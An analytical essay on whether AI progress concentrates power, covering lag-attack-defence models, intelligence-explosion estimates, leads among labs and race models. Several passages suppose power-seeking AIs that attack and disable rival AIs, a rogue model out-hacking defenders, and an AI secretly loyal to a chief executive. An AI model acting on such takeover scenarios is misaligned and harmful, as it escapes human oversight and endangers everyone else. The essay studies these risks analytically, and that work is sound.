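These are good reasons to build such defences, but they don't show that it is safe to release a dangerous model before the defences exist. Fitting air filters in most public buildings would take years, while a released model can spread in a day. A developer that waits too long can still release the model, but it can't undo a release that came too early. Naam's worry about concentrated power is a reason to keep any restriction narrow, because withholding only models with dangerous biological abilities would concentrate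 much less power than withholding every advanced model.

### When the best models stay private

Wide access protects people less as the best private models move further ahead of the models the public can use. Suppose an attacker with a private model can find 99% of the flaws in the example. The attacker can then use an average of 0.1 flaws if defenders can also find 99%, about 1 if they can find 90%, and about 5 if they can find 50%.

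The attacker might be a thief who stole the model, a government that took control of it, a manager inside the company, or the AI itself. More defenders could check more software, but if they all used the same public model, they would miss the same flaws. Wide access could still be enough against ordinary criminals, who would also be using public models, but it would help much less against a rogue system that was better than any public model.

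Some defenses don't require a model as good as the attacker's. AISI found that Mythos Preview could break into weakly secured systems, and it recommends ordinary precautions such as regular updates, strict access controls, and thorough activity logs. Offline backups can limit the damage from an attack that nobody could have prevented. It is uncertain how long such measures would hold against a much stronger model, partly because the simulated networks AISI used had no active defenders.

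A large private lead can also help defenders if the company that holds it lets them use its best model, as happened in Project Glasswing. But defenders would then depend on that company's choices. They may not know whether they have its best model or an older one, and the company could keep its next model for itself.

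## How large a lead would end the balance?

A company that kept its best model for itself might be far ahead of its rivals and still be unable to overpower them. The outcome would depend on how far behind the rivals were, how long they needed to prepare a defence, and how long the company's AI needed to attack.

### Attack time, defence time and lag

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein combine these three times in their lag-attack-defence model, which has two AI systems that both seek power. Each goes through a "takeoff", which begins when the AI comes into existence and ends when it is acting freely and can plan an attack or a defence. The follower begins its takeoff later than the leader, and this delay is the lag, L. After its takeoff, the leader needs time A to carry out an attack that would permanently disable an undefended rival. The follower needs time D to complete a defence.

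Counting from the start of the leader's takeoff, the leader can attack after the takeoff time plus A. The follower is safe after L plus the takeoff time plus D. The leader therefore dominates if

A < L + D.

Takeoff time cancels out if it is the same for both AIs, so a takeoff of a week gives the same result as one of ten years. If the follower had a shorter takeoff, perhaps because it could copy the leader's methods, the time it saved would reduce its effective lag.

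Under this condition, a lead has to be longer than A − D to end the balance. If an attack takes 30 days and a defence takes 10, any lead of more than 20 days is enough. If the two take equally long, a lead of one day is enough.

The model favours the attacker because the follower starts late. With a 30-day attack and a 25-day lag, the follower has only five days to complete its defence. If the lag is longer than the attack, the follower loses even if it could defend itself instantly, because the attack comes before the follower's takeoff ends.

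Nobody knows these times, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein show how to turn rough beliefs about them into a probability. In their first example, someone expects the lag to last months and attack and defence to take days, with defence about twice as quick as attack. This person gives a probability to each possible order of the three times:

| Order, from longest to shortest | Probability | Does the leader dominate? |
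|---|---|---|
| Lag, attack, defence | 70% | Yes |
| Lag, defence, attack | 20% | Yes |
| Defence, attack, lag | 1% | Yes |
| Defence, lag, attack | 1% | Yes |
| Attack, lag, defence | 4% | Depends on the exact times |
| Attack, defence, lag | 4% | Depends on the exact times |

The four certain cases add up to 92%, which is a lower bound because the leader may also win when the attack takes longest. If defence takes five days, a 10-day attack would succeed against a lag of six days but not three.

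Their second method gives each time a normal distribution, with an average and a standard deviation (SD). If the unit is days, their two examples are:

| Lag | Attack time | Defence time | Chance that the leader dominates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (SD 3) | 6 (SD 1) | 3 (SD 1) | Almost 100% |
| 15 (SD 3) | 30 (SD 3) | 3 (SD 1) | 0.3% |

On average, the follower is 57 days too late in the first example and has 12 days to spare in the second. The results are clear-cut partly because the standard deviations are small. If the lag and the attack time in the second example each had a standard deviation of 10 days, the chance that the leader dominates would rise from 0.3% to about 20%. All these inputs are invented to illustrate the method, so the results are not forecasts.

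Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue provisionally that defence will take longer than attack, and that rivals will lag behind the leader for longer than an attack takes. Either would be enough for the leader to dominate. As evidence about defence, they note that attackers tend to have the advantage in cybersecurity, at least while both sides invest little. They have less evidence about the lag, which they expect to be shorter if many developers are competing and longer if capabilities grow in unpredictable jumps.

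### Would the leader attack?

In the simple model, the leader attacks as soon as it can, whatever the risk. Later in the draft, each AI weighs what it could gain and lose. Suppose the leader values victory at 100, peace at 60 and a failed attack at 0. It should attack only if its chance of success is above 60%. If a failed attack were worth 50, a chance of just over 20% would be enough. A leader that could probably win might therefore hold back if failure would leave it much worse off than peace, for example because other AIs would retaliate or refuse to trade with it.

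Allowing the follower to attack changes little. Its attack would succeed only if A + L < D, so the lag now makes success harder. Uncertainty about who is ahead matters more. An AI that might be second has less reason to attack, because it is less likely to win, and more reason to defend itself, because the real leader might be about to attack.

Having more rivals also makes domination harder. If the leader had a 90% chance of defeating each rival, independently of the others, it would have a 59% chance of defeating all five of five rivals and a 35% chance of defeating all ten of ten. It would also have to divide its resources among the attacks. But if all the rivals had the same flaw, a single method might defeat them all. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore see an advantage in variety among AIs, although they note that many different kinds of AI might be harder to align than many similar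 ones.

They don't relax every assumption. They still rule out bargaining, because a follower's concessions would not remove the leader's reason to attack later. They also assume that a completed defence always works, so a follower that finished in time would be safe even from an AI a thousand times as capable. This is hard to believe, and they suggest that future work could replace it with a formula from the economics of conflict. One version gives the leader's chance of winning as

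C₁ᵐ / (C₁ᵐ + C₂ᵐ),

where C₁ and C₂ are the computing power that the leader and the follower spend on the conflict, and m reflects how decisive an advantage is. The outcome would then depend on how much stronger the leader was, as well as on how many months it was ahead.

### The same lag at a faster pace

Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, argues that a gap of a few months between companies would become a much larger gap in capability if AI greatly sped up AI research. If capability doubles every T months, a leader that is L months ahead is 2^(L/T) times as capable as its rival. The table shows what a three-month lead would mean at different speeds. Its last column uses the conflict formula with m = 1, treating capability as if it were computing power:

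| Doubling time | Leader's capability as a multiple of its rival's | Leader's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 1.8 | 64% |
| 1 month | 8 | 89% |
| Half a month | 64 | 98% |

These figures are only illustrative, because nobody knows the right value of m and test scores don't measure strategic power. If an AI can complete tasks twice as long as a rival can, it isn't necessarily twice as good at defeating that rival.

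If the doubling time stays constant, so does the ratio between the two AIs. If progress accelerates, the ratio grows even though the follower stays three months behind. If progress slows, the ratio shrinks. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein discuss an example of Bostrom's in which an AI takes nine months to get from human level to a "crossover point", after which its own work drives most of its improvement, and then three more months to become a strong superintelligence. An AI with a six-month lead would become a strong superintelligence three months before its rival reached the crossover point.

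This acceleration makes no difference in the simple model, because the lag is still six months. Bostrom's view is more plausible if a much more capable attacker can break through defences that would stop an attacker only as capable as the defender.

Making attack and defence faster can hurt the follower even in the simple model. In another example, an attack takes 100 days, a defence takes 50 and the follower lags by 51, so its defence is ready one day too late. If a shortage of resources made attack and defence each take 50% longer, the defence would be ready with 24 days to spare. Better AI could hurt the follower by speeding up both while the lag stayed the same.

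### When would automated research accelerate?

Progress might not keep accelerating even if AIs did all the research. Better AIs would do more research, but new discoveries would also become harder to make. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) builds on earlier work by Davidson and Daniel Eth that compares these two effects using r, the number of times AI software doubles each time total research effort doubles. Software has doubled when the improvement is worth as much as running twice as many copies of the AI on the same chips. Each doubling takes less time than the one before if r is above 1, and more time if r is below 1.

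Davidson and Houlden estimate that r is about 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, and that progress has roughly a 60% chance of accelerating at first. They start from 1.4, based on data from image-recognition software, and make several adjustments. The largest is to double it, because more efficient training also makes AIs more capable. Small machine-learning experiments suggest a multiplier of about 1.7 instead, and studies of human productivity suggest 2.5. With 1.7 and the other adjustments unchanged, r would be about 1.0, on the border between acceleration and slowdown.

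*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites newer estimates of r, ranging from 1.2 to 1.9, for three areas of AI research. If r stayed that high and nothing else held research back, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation, so a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

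These estimates are about what would happen after full automation. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) consider whether AI already contributes enough for acceleration to sustain itself. They calculate that this would require each one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general AI capability, to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that each point has recently added about 9%, though this figure seems to be rising.

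A lead of a few months could become a very large lead in capability, even without further acceleration after the initial speed-up. Davidson and Houlden expect full automation to immediately make software progress 2 to 32 times faster, with a median of 8. They assume that software has recently become twice as good every three months, so an eightfold speed-up would shorten each doubling to about 11 days. If a company automated its research three months before its rival, its software would double eight times in those months, becoming 256 times as good. With a twofold speed-up, it would become only four times as good.

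With the model's median values, each doubling takes only about 3% less time than the last, so the initial speed-up matters much more to a three-month lead than whether r is slightly above or below 1. Davidson and Houlden also assume that r falls steadily to zero as software approaches its limits. If r started at 1.2, it would drop below 1 a sixth of the way there, and the acceleration would end.

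One forecast gives a 60% chance that more than three years of progress at recent rates would fit into one year, and a 20% chance that more than ten years would. At three times the recent pace, a three-month lead would be worth nine months of progress at recent rates, and at ten times the pace it would be worth two and a half years.

### How many improvements fit into a lead?

A shortage of computing power could hold the leader back, because researchers need it to test their ideas. Chan and colleagues review limited evidence suggesting that better software alone could not cause an intelligence explosion if the necessary experiments had to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. It is unclear whether they would have to, since small experiments can sometimes predict what will work at a larger scale.

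A lack of data could also slow progress more in some fields than in others. An AI can quickly test whether a change to a program works, while biological research often needs slow real-world experiments. A company could therefore gain a huge lead in programming and a much smaller one in biology.

Training time also limits how much a company can gain from a lead. A major training run can take three months or more, so a company with a three-month lead might complete only one more generation of AI than its rival, however quickly its AIs came up with new ideas. The size of the advantage depends on how many cycles of improvement fit into the lead. If each generation is 50% better than the last and a cycle takes three months, a three-month lead puts the company ahead by a factor of 1.5. If a cycle takes two weeks, about six fit into the same lead, and the company is ahead by a factor of about 11.

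In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) calls the length of this cycle the generation time. Some models of self-improving AI predict that capability would head towards infinity by a certain date. Ord shows that this can't happen unless the generation time rapidly approaches zero, no matter how much better each generation is than the last. Companies could shorten the cycle by training more efficiently or by repeatedly improving one model instead of starting again. But Ord expects that faster-than-exponential growth would probably end once they could shorten the cycle no further.

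### Catching up by copying

A follower doesn't have to make every discovery itself. It can study what the leader releases, avoid approaches the leader has abandoned, hire the leader's staff, or steal the leader's plans or trained models. It can also train its own model on the answers of the leader's model, a method called distillation. Chan and colleagues suggest that this kind of diffusion could help preserve checks on power.

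Copying limits how many months ahead the leader can get, but two months could still be a very large gap in capability. If rivals could copy every advance within two months, the leader would be at most four times as capable as they are if capability doubled every month, and at most 16 times as capable if it doubled every half-month.

Automated research could also make copying harder. A leader that kept its best model private would give rivals no answers to train on. Employees who changed companies could pass on only what they understood, and Chan and colleagues warn that people may lose expertise as they do less of the research.

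Stealing the model would still work, and a thief with a month-old copy would be only a month behind. But a thief with a tenth of the leader's computing power could run only a tenth as many copies, and would have less for developing the next model.

### Turning capability into power

To have a decisive strategic advantage, the leader must be able to overpower all its rivals together. If capabilities added up, a leader 1.8 times as capable as each rival would be weaker than any two of them combined, while one 64 times as capable would be stronger than 63 combined. But capabilities may not add up this way, just as a crowd of average chess players will rarely find a champion's best moves. To stop the leader, the rivals would also have to agree to work together before it was too late.

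Cotra describes two ways a company's lead could give it power over a state. The police and armed forces might depend on the company's AI because no other system could protect them from AI attacks. If the AI were secretly loyal to the company's chief executive, the government would be relying on something like a foreign double agent. Alternatively, the company could keep its best AI private and use it to develop weapons that threatened the US military.

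Chan and colleagues add that a state could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, for example in cyberspace. People with secret access to the best AI could use it to persuade important officials. In the longer run, if government work were automated, someone would need fewer people's cooperation to seize power.

An AI might carry out a cyberattack within days, while new weapons could require years of experiments and construction. If a rival is three months behind and needs six months to prepare a defence, the leader in the simple model would win with a cyberattack that took a week, but not with weapons that took a year to build. Chan and colleagues accept that even an AI far more capable than people in every field might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation all take time.

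This step from capability to power is the least understood. The estimates of r are rough, but they are based on measurements of real research. There are no comparable measurements of how long an AI would need to disable its rivals, or how long the rivals would need to protect themselves.

We can't tell from tests of AI research ability how large a lead would end the balance. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as making AI software more efficient, from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy, and progress could speed up in the narrow ones alone. A company whose AI was 64 times as good at AI research as its rivals' might have only a small advantage in war or politics. But a much smaller lead could end the balance if the company's AI found a serious flaw shared by all its rivals' computers.

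## Is AI capability becoming more concentrated?

Nobody knows how large a lead would end the balance, but several groups have measured the current leads. In late 2026, the best public models from different companies and countries were only a few months apart. Computing power was much less evenly shared, developers had stronger unreleased models, and at least one company seemed to be speeding up.

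### Anthropic, OpenAI and Google

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines the results of many tests in its Intelligence Index. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) lists the scores for October 23, 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points, followed by Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with 55. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon both had 53.

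Claude Fable 5.1, another Anthropic model, also scored 53. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI and Google was therefore no larger than the gap between two of its own models, which suggests that the three companies were roughly level. But the index is an average, so a company could match its rivals on it and still be far ahead in hacking or AI research, which would matter more in a struggle for power.

Revenue may predict future gaps in capability better than test scores do, because it pays for computing power. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* estimates that Anthropic's revenue has been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI's three- to fourfold. If two companies started with equal revenue and grew by factors of 10 and 3.5 a year, the faster one would have 74% of their combined revenue after one year and 89% after two. Growth that fast can't last long. The comparison also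 leaves out Google, which can pay for AI from its other businesses.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

For each open-weight model, Raschka finds the first public closed model that scored at least as well on another Artificial Analysis scale, the Progress Index, and counts the days between them. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 52 days behind when Moonshot began selling access to it on October 23, 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on November 4, and 93 days behind by December 3. The gap grew only because time passed. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind on December 3.

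The gap in capability may be growing even if the lag in days is not. On December 3, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points, Kimi had 337 and Ergo had 323. Kimi was 93 days behind the leading closed models and 84 days ahead of Ergo, but the first lag corresponds to 31 points and the second to 14. If a point represents the same improvement throughout the scale, the leaders improved about twice as fast after September as in the three months before, but a handful of releases is too few to establish a trend.

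The Intelligence Index also shows the gap widening. Kimi was 3 points behind the leader in October. By December 4, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026), it was about 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models. Newer closed models probably explain most of the change, although Artificial Analysis also replaces some of the tests between versions of the index.

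Other estimates of the lag use different tests. Epoch AI uses its own Capabilities Index. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and separates tests with public questions from tests with secret ones. *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses the Intelligence Index.

| Estimate | Tests | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Progress Index | 3 months |
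| Epoch AI, average since January 2026 | Epoch Capabilities Index | 4 months |
| *How far behind is open-source AI?* | Intelligence Index | 2 to 3.5 months recently |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 9 public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 8 private tests | 8 to 10 months |

Public tests are more likely than private ones to overstate a model's ability, because developers can train a model to do well on them or accidentally include their questions in the training data. If open-weight developers do this more than closed ones, most of the lag estimates in the table are too short. In cybersecurity, Epoch AI estimated a lag of six to seven months, which is also longer than the general indexes suggest.

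The estimates disagree about the past too. *How far behind is open-source AI?* finds the widest gap, 9.8 months, around the release of DeepSeek's V3 in December 2024. *How far behind are open models?* finds the smallest gap around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. Both could be right if R1 closed most of the gap within a month. A single release can apparently change the gap that much, so a trend based on a few releases isn't very reliable.

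Tests also become less useful for telling models apart as models improve. SemiAnalysis therefore divides the history of open models into eras and judges 2023 models by four benchmarks that helped define the state of the art at the time.

Overall, these figures suggest that AI capability is spreading, since anyone with enough hardware can run a model nearly as good as the best public ones from a few months earlier. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026) argues that whether this continues may depend more on money than on skill. Closed developers might pull ahead by training their models directly on user feedback, which developers see much less of when their models run on other people's computers.

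### The United States and China

Kimi K3.1 Pro had the highest score of any Chinese model in October, so its lag also roughly measures China's lag. According to Raschka's figures, China's public models were about three months behind America's in early December, but its open-weight models were about three months ahead of America's.

Computing power is distributed very differently. Segal reports that in May 2025 the United States had about 75% of the world's GPU cluster performance, a measure of how well groups of AI chips work together. China had 15%, and all other countries combined had about 10%. These figures are a year and a half old, and both the United States and China have built data centres since. Talent is harder to assign to either country, because China trains nearly half of the world's top researchers while the United States attracts many of the best.

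Copying a rival's discoveries can keep a country close in model quality, but not in how many instances of a model it can run. In the conflict formula that Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest, a five-to-one advantage in computing power gives the stronger side an 83% chance of winning if the exponent m is 1, and 96% if m is 2. This calculation treats each country as a single agent, but several competing companies each control part of America's computing power. A country can therefore dominate the world's supply even if none of its companies does.

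China could also slow the spread of its models. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) describes an October 16 draft that would put export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. The draft exempts technology that is already public and would simplify licensing for open-source exports, so it might change little. But if Chinese developers stopped releasing weights, the best new open-weight models would probably be American. In Raschka's December figures, the lag for American open-weight models was almost twice as long as Kimi's.

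### Models that companies keep to themselves

All these comparisons use public models, and Raschka warns that developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Anthropic, for example, kept models of Mythos Preview's class from the public for about two months. If every leading company holds back its best model for two months, the gaps between them stay the same, but everyone else is two months further behind than it appears from public scores. If only the leader does this, a rival that seems three months behind is actually five months behind.

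dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, tried to estimate the private lead from a graph of Anthropic's internal scores. Two unreleased models scored 1.6 to 1.7 points higher than public models from the same dates. At the recent rate of 29 points a year, that is about three weeks of progress. This is a small lead, but the graph included only the models that Anthropic allowed outsiders to describe.

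Companies also have far more computing power for running their models than the public does. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford's rough guess that they use 10,000 times as much. So even if a company released its best model the day it finished training, it could do much more with that model than its customers could. This private advantage is strong evidence of concentration, although nobody outside the companies can measure it well.

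### Is Anthropic pulling away?

The best evidence of what happens inside a leading company comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its staff examined Anthropic's internal data for eleven weeks between August and October 2026 and held about fifteen interviews. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the findings in detail.

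METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. The main evidence is a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index that Anthropic calculates for its own models. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

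When METR included models from every developer, the estimate fell to 1.4 times the old pace. The difference could mean that Anthropic is pulling ahead of its rivals, but METR suggests two other explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If Anthropic moved at 1.9 times the old pace and a rival that started level moved at 1.4 times, the rival would be about three months behind after a year.

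METR is confident that the acceleration didn't come from faster growth in training compute, and guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of it. This matters for concentration because rivals may be able to copy a clever training method, but if the speed-up comes from having the best AI to do research, the leader could keep renewing its advantage. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR found no obvious bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

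Anthropic's progress may instead have jumped once, when it built the larger Mythos models, and then continued at the old rate. Rivals could match a single jump by building larger models of their own. Mowshowitz thinks this was a defensible reading of the public models, but that the scores of unreleased models rule it out. dprkay finds that a jump fits the data quite well if progress also became 1.63 times as fast afterwards. That lasting speedup would be smaller than METR's main estimate, but still substantial.

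Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". If the redacted information could do that, Anthropic knows useful things that its rivals don't, which is a sign of concentration. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and capabilities. METR took no payment for the assessment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR also acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

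Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI-driven acceleration, whether observed or only expected. In a November 10 securities filing, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, basing this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed the early warning threshold, though METR agreed that they posed little risk of catastrophe. Mowshowitz quotes Cotra, who works at METR, as also interpreting the evidence to mean that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold.

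### Google's conflicting reports

In October, by contrast, Google DeepMind said it had found no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, 2026). Its internal measure of capability had risen steadily. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, but the lab attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment.

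If Anthropic were moving at 1.9 times the old pace and Google DeepMind at the old pace, a gap of almost six months would open between them in a year. But according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said in late November that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. He meant that AI systems help scientists design, train and debug their successors.

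Both statements can be true, because AI could contribute a lot to each new model without speeding up progress, for example if discoveries were also becoming harder to make. More frequent releases don't prove faster progress either, since each new model might be a smaller improvement. The October report deserves more weight because it rested on measurements, whereas Kavukcuoglu gave a general impression in an interview. But the report is weak evidence that Google DeepMind is falling behind, because no outside group has assessed the company the way METR assessed Anthropic.

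### How close are AIs to replacing human researchers?

A company that no longer needs human researchers could speed up much more. Anthropic estimates that its AI led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Humans still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and may do nearly all of it by the end of that year.

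METR's *time horizon*, a broader measure of how AIs compare with people, is the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models now reach up to 27 hours. On this trend, a model three months behind the best public models would have a time horizon of about 15 hours, and one six months behind would have about 8.5 hours.

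These tasks suit AIs unusually well because most are software tasks with answers that a computer can check. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which explains METR's method, notes that AI agents do substantially worse when evaluators judge their work as a whole. METR also tested models on tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models designed new tests of AI, METR's staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

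Equal increases in time horizon aren't always equal increases in ability, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AIs than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Tasks between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard, while above that range difficulty rose steadily with each doubling of task length. This casts more doubt on the early part of METR's trend than on the recent part, and it makes the recent pace more impressive.

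Naam (2026), *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that companies' own records show far less ability than extrapolations from such tests suggest. He compares the length of research tasks that AIs can complete with 80% reliability. The length estimated from METR's measurements was 33 times the figure from OpenAI's internal work and 41 times the figure from Google's. He also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

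Real research is messier than a test, so Naam is probably right that people still matter more than the time horizons suggest. METR's findings at Anthropic partly support his view, since AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself. But AI can speed up researchers without fully replacing them, and METR's estimate of a doubled pace already reflects the difficulties of real work.

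Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) shortened their timelines considerably after METR's assessment. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they expect that sometime in 2027 a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Before the assessment, even the member of the group who expected the fastest progress gave only a 50% chance of this happening before 2029. They assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development much.

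If they are right, parity between humans and AIs may disappear first in AI research. The humans who control computing power, money and the law might still be able to stop the AIs, but they would have less to offer in exchange for the AIs' help.

### How many different models are in use?

A million agents from different companies could still depend on only a few models. Interconnects counts four substantive providers of closed models. Many more developers release open-weight models, but users concentrate heavily on a few of those models. *How far behind is open-source AI?* tracks 324 open models, only 23 of which set a new record among open models when released. It credits four Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax, with keeping close to the best closed models.

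That makes perhaps eight developers with models at or near the frontier. The number of providers overstates variety if most users choose the same one. Economists sometimes measure concentration by squaring each provider's share, adding the squares, and dividing 1 by the total. If four providers each supplied a quarter of all agents, the result would be 4. If one supplied 70% and the others 10% each, the result would be about 1.9, close to that for two equal providers.

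Even this count depends on different companies' models failing independently, but they make many of the same mistakes. Models from the same company can be even more similar. dprkay suspects that two of the unreleased Anthropic models are different versions of public ones, built on the same initial training. A company that released ten such models would increase the number of products on sale without adding much independence.

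More people can run a strong model than two years ago, but the variety of model designs has not grown to match. A hidden flaw in one popular family could therefore affect a very large share of the world's agents at once.

### Why small gaps may not last

The small gaps between public models arose while people still did most AI research, so they are weak evidence of what would happen if AIs took over that research at one company before its rivals. Suppose the leader automates its research three months before a follower, and automation triples the leader's pace. If the follower's pace also triples when it automates, it stays three months behind, but each month of lag now equals three months of progress at the old pace. Suppose instead that the follower has less computing power and reaches only 1.5 times the old pace. It would then be seven and a half months behind a year after the leader automates,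 a gap equal to nearly two years of progress at the old pace.

Automation might not cause runaway progress. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the feedback loop into three steps. Better AI provides more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. He thinks METR's evidence makes the first step look much stronger than he had believed, because recent improvements in AI have greatly increased useful labour. He thinks it makes the other two steps look only slightly stronger.

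The second step could still fail if companies run short of computing power for experiments. Anthropic has roughly doubled its pace without reaching that limit, which in Davidson's view rules out the strictest bottleneck theories, but a shortage could begin later. He adds that some new methods may only work at larger scales of training, so better ideas alone might not be enough. He concludes that progress is more likely to keep accelerating than he previously thought, but that this is far from certain. Even if it doesn't, he expects automation to make progress two to three times as fast.

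A shortage of computing power would slow everyone, but it would favour whoever had the most. Computing power is the resource in which the United States has the clearest advantage over China. A shortage could therefore prevent an explosion in capability and still leave followers further behind.

In November 2026, the research organisation Forethought estimated a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and developers succeed in aligning it. The estimate relies heavily on judgement because there are no past cases to count. Someone who gave superintelligence an 80% chance of arriving this century, and a 60% chance of being aligned if it did, would put the chance that both happen and fewer than 25 people end up in control at about 11%. The remaining cases include some in which misaligned AIs are in control,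 so a low figure isn't necessarily good news.

Rule by fewer than 25 people also wouldn't require one dominant agent, because those people might head several rival companies or governments that could still restrain one another. Everyone else would then depend on what those few people wanted and what they agreed among themselves.

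## Should anyone try to keep several developers level?

Governments could try to preserve the small gaps between developers, for example by giving more computing power to companies that fell behind. Cotra discusses keeping several companies at the same level but prefers other remedies. She thinks this balance would be hard to engineer precisely, and that a tighter race would leave companies less room to make their AI safe.

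### How a close race lowers safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this second problem. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to µ, and chooses a level of safety s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. If e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

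Suppose there are two teams, µ and e both equal 1, and neither team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If both choose the same safety level, s, each has a 50% chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety by one percentage point raises its chance of winning by about one point, which is worth 0.01 × s. But in the 50% of cases where it would have won anyway, the cut makes a disaster one point more likely, for an average loss of 0.01 × 0.5. At a safety level of 0.9, the gain is 0.009 and the loss is 0.005, so both teams cut their safety. They stop at 0.5, where the gain equals the loss and the chance of disaster is 50%.

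With five teams, each has only a 20% chance of winning, so it will probably never face the extra risk it takes. The expected loss from each one-point cut in safety falls to 0.002, and the teams keep cutting until safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. In general, the teams choose a safety level of s = µ/(en), where n is the number of teams, or complete safety if this is above 1.

The danger grows if every team knows how capable the others are. The leader then takes just enough risk to stay ahead of the second team, and its safety is its lead divided by e. With e at 1, the leader takes a 10% risk of disaster if it is ahead by 0.9 and a 90% risk if it is ahead by 0.1. Averaged over all possible leads, the risk is 67% with two teams and 83% with five. A policy that kept developers exactly level, and let them see this, would produce the worst case in the model.

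Adding teams doesn't always increase the risk. If each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With µ at 5 and e at 0.5, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. Reducing enmity always lowers the risk. In the first example, halving enmity would eliminate the risk with two teams and lower the risk with five from 80% to 60%.

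*Multipolar worlds will compete away >90% of net value*, a comment on the EA Forum, lists several later models of AI races and concludes that most reach the same conclusion, at least in their worst cases. But the model by Armstrong and colleagues leaves out some reasons for caution, such as customers who avoid unsafe products. It also assumes that a leader uses its whole lead for safety, when a real company might use it to get further ahead. Apart from the rivals' disappointment, the model treats any AI that works as a success, whatever its owner does with it, even though people want several developers mainly because they fear what a single owner might do.

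### War and competition between equals

Adding developers also raises the chance that one of them builds something catastrophic. If each had an independent 5% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one did would rise from 5% with one developer to about 40% with ten. More developers make it more likely that at least one AI is aligned, but that helps only if the aligned AIs can stop the dangerous one in time.

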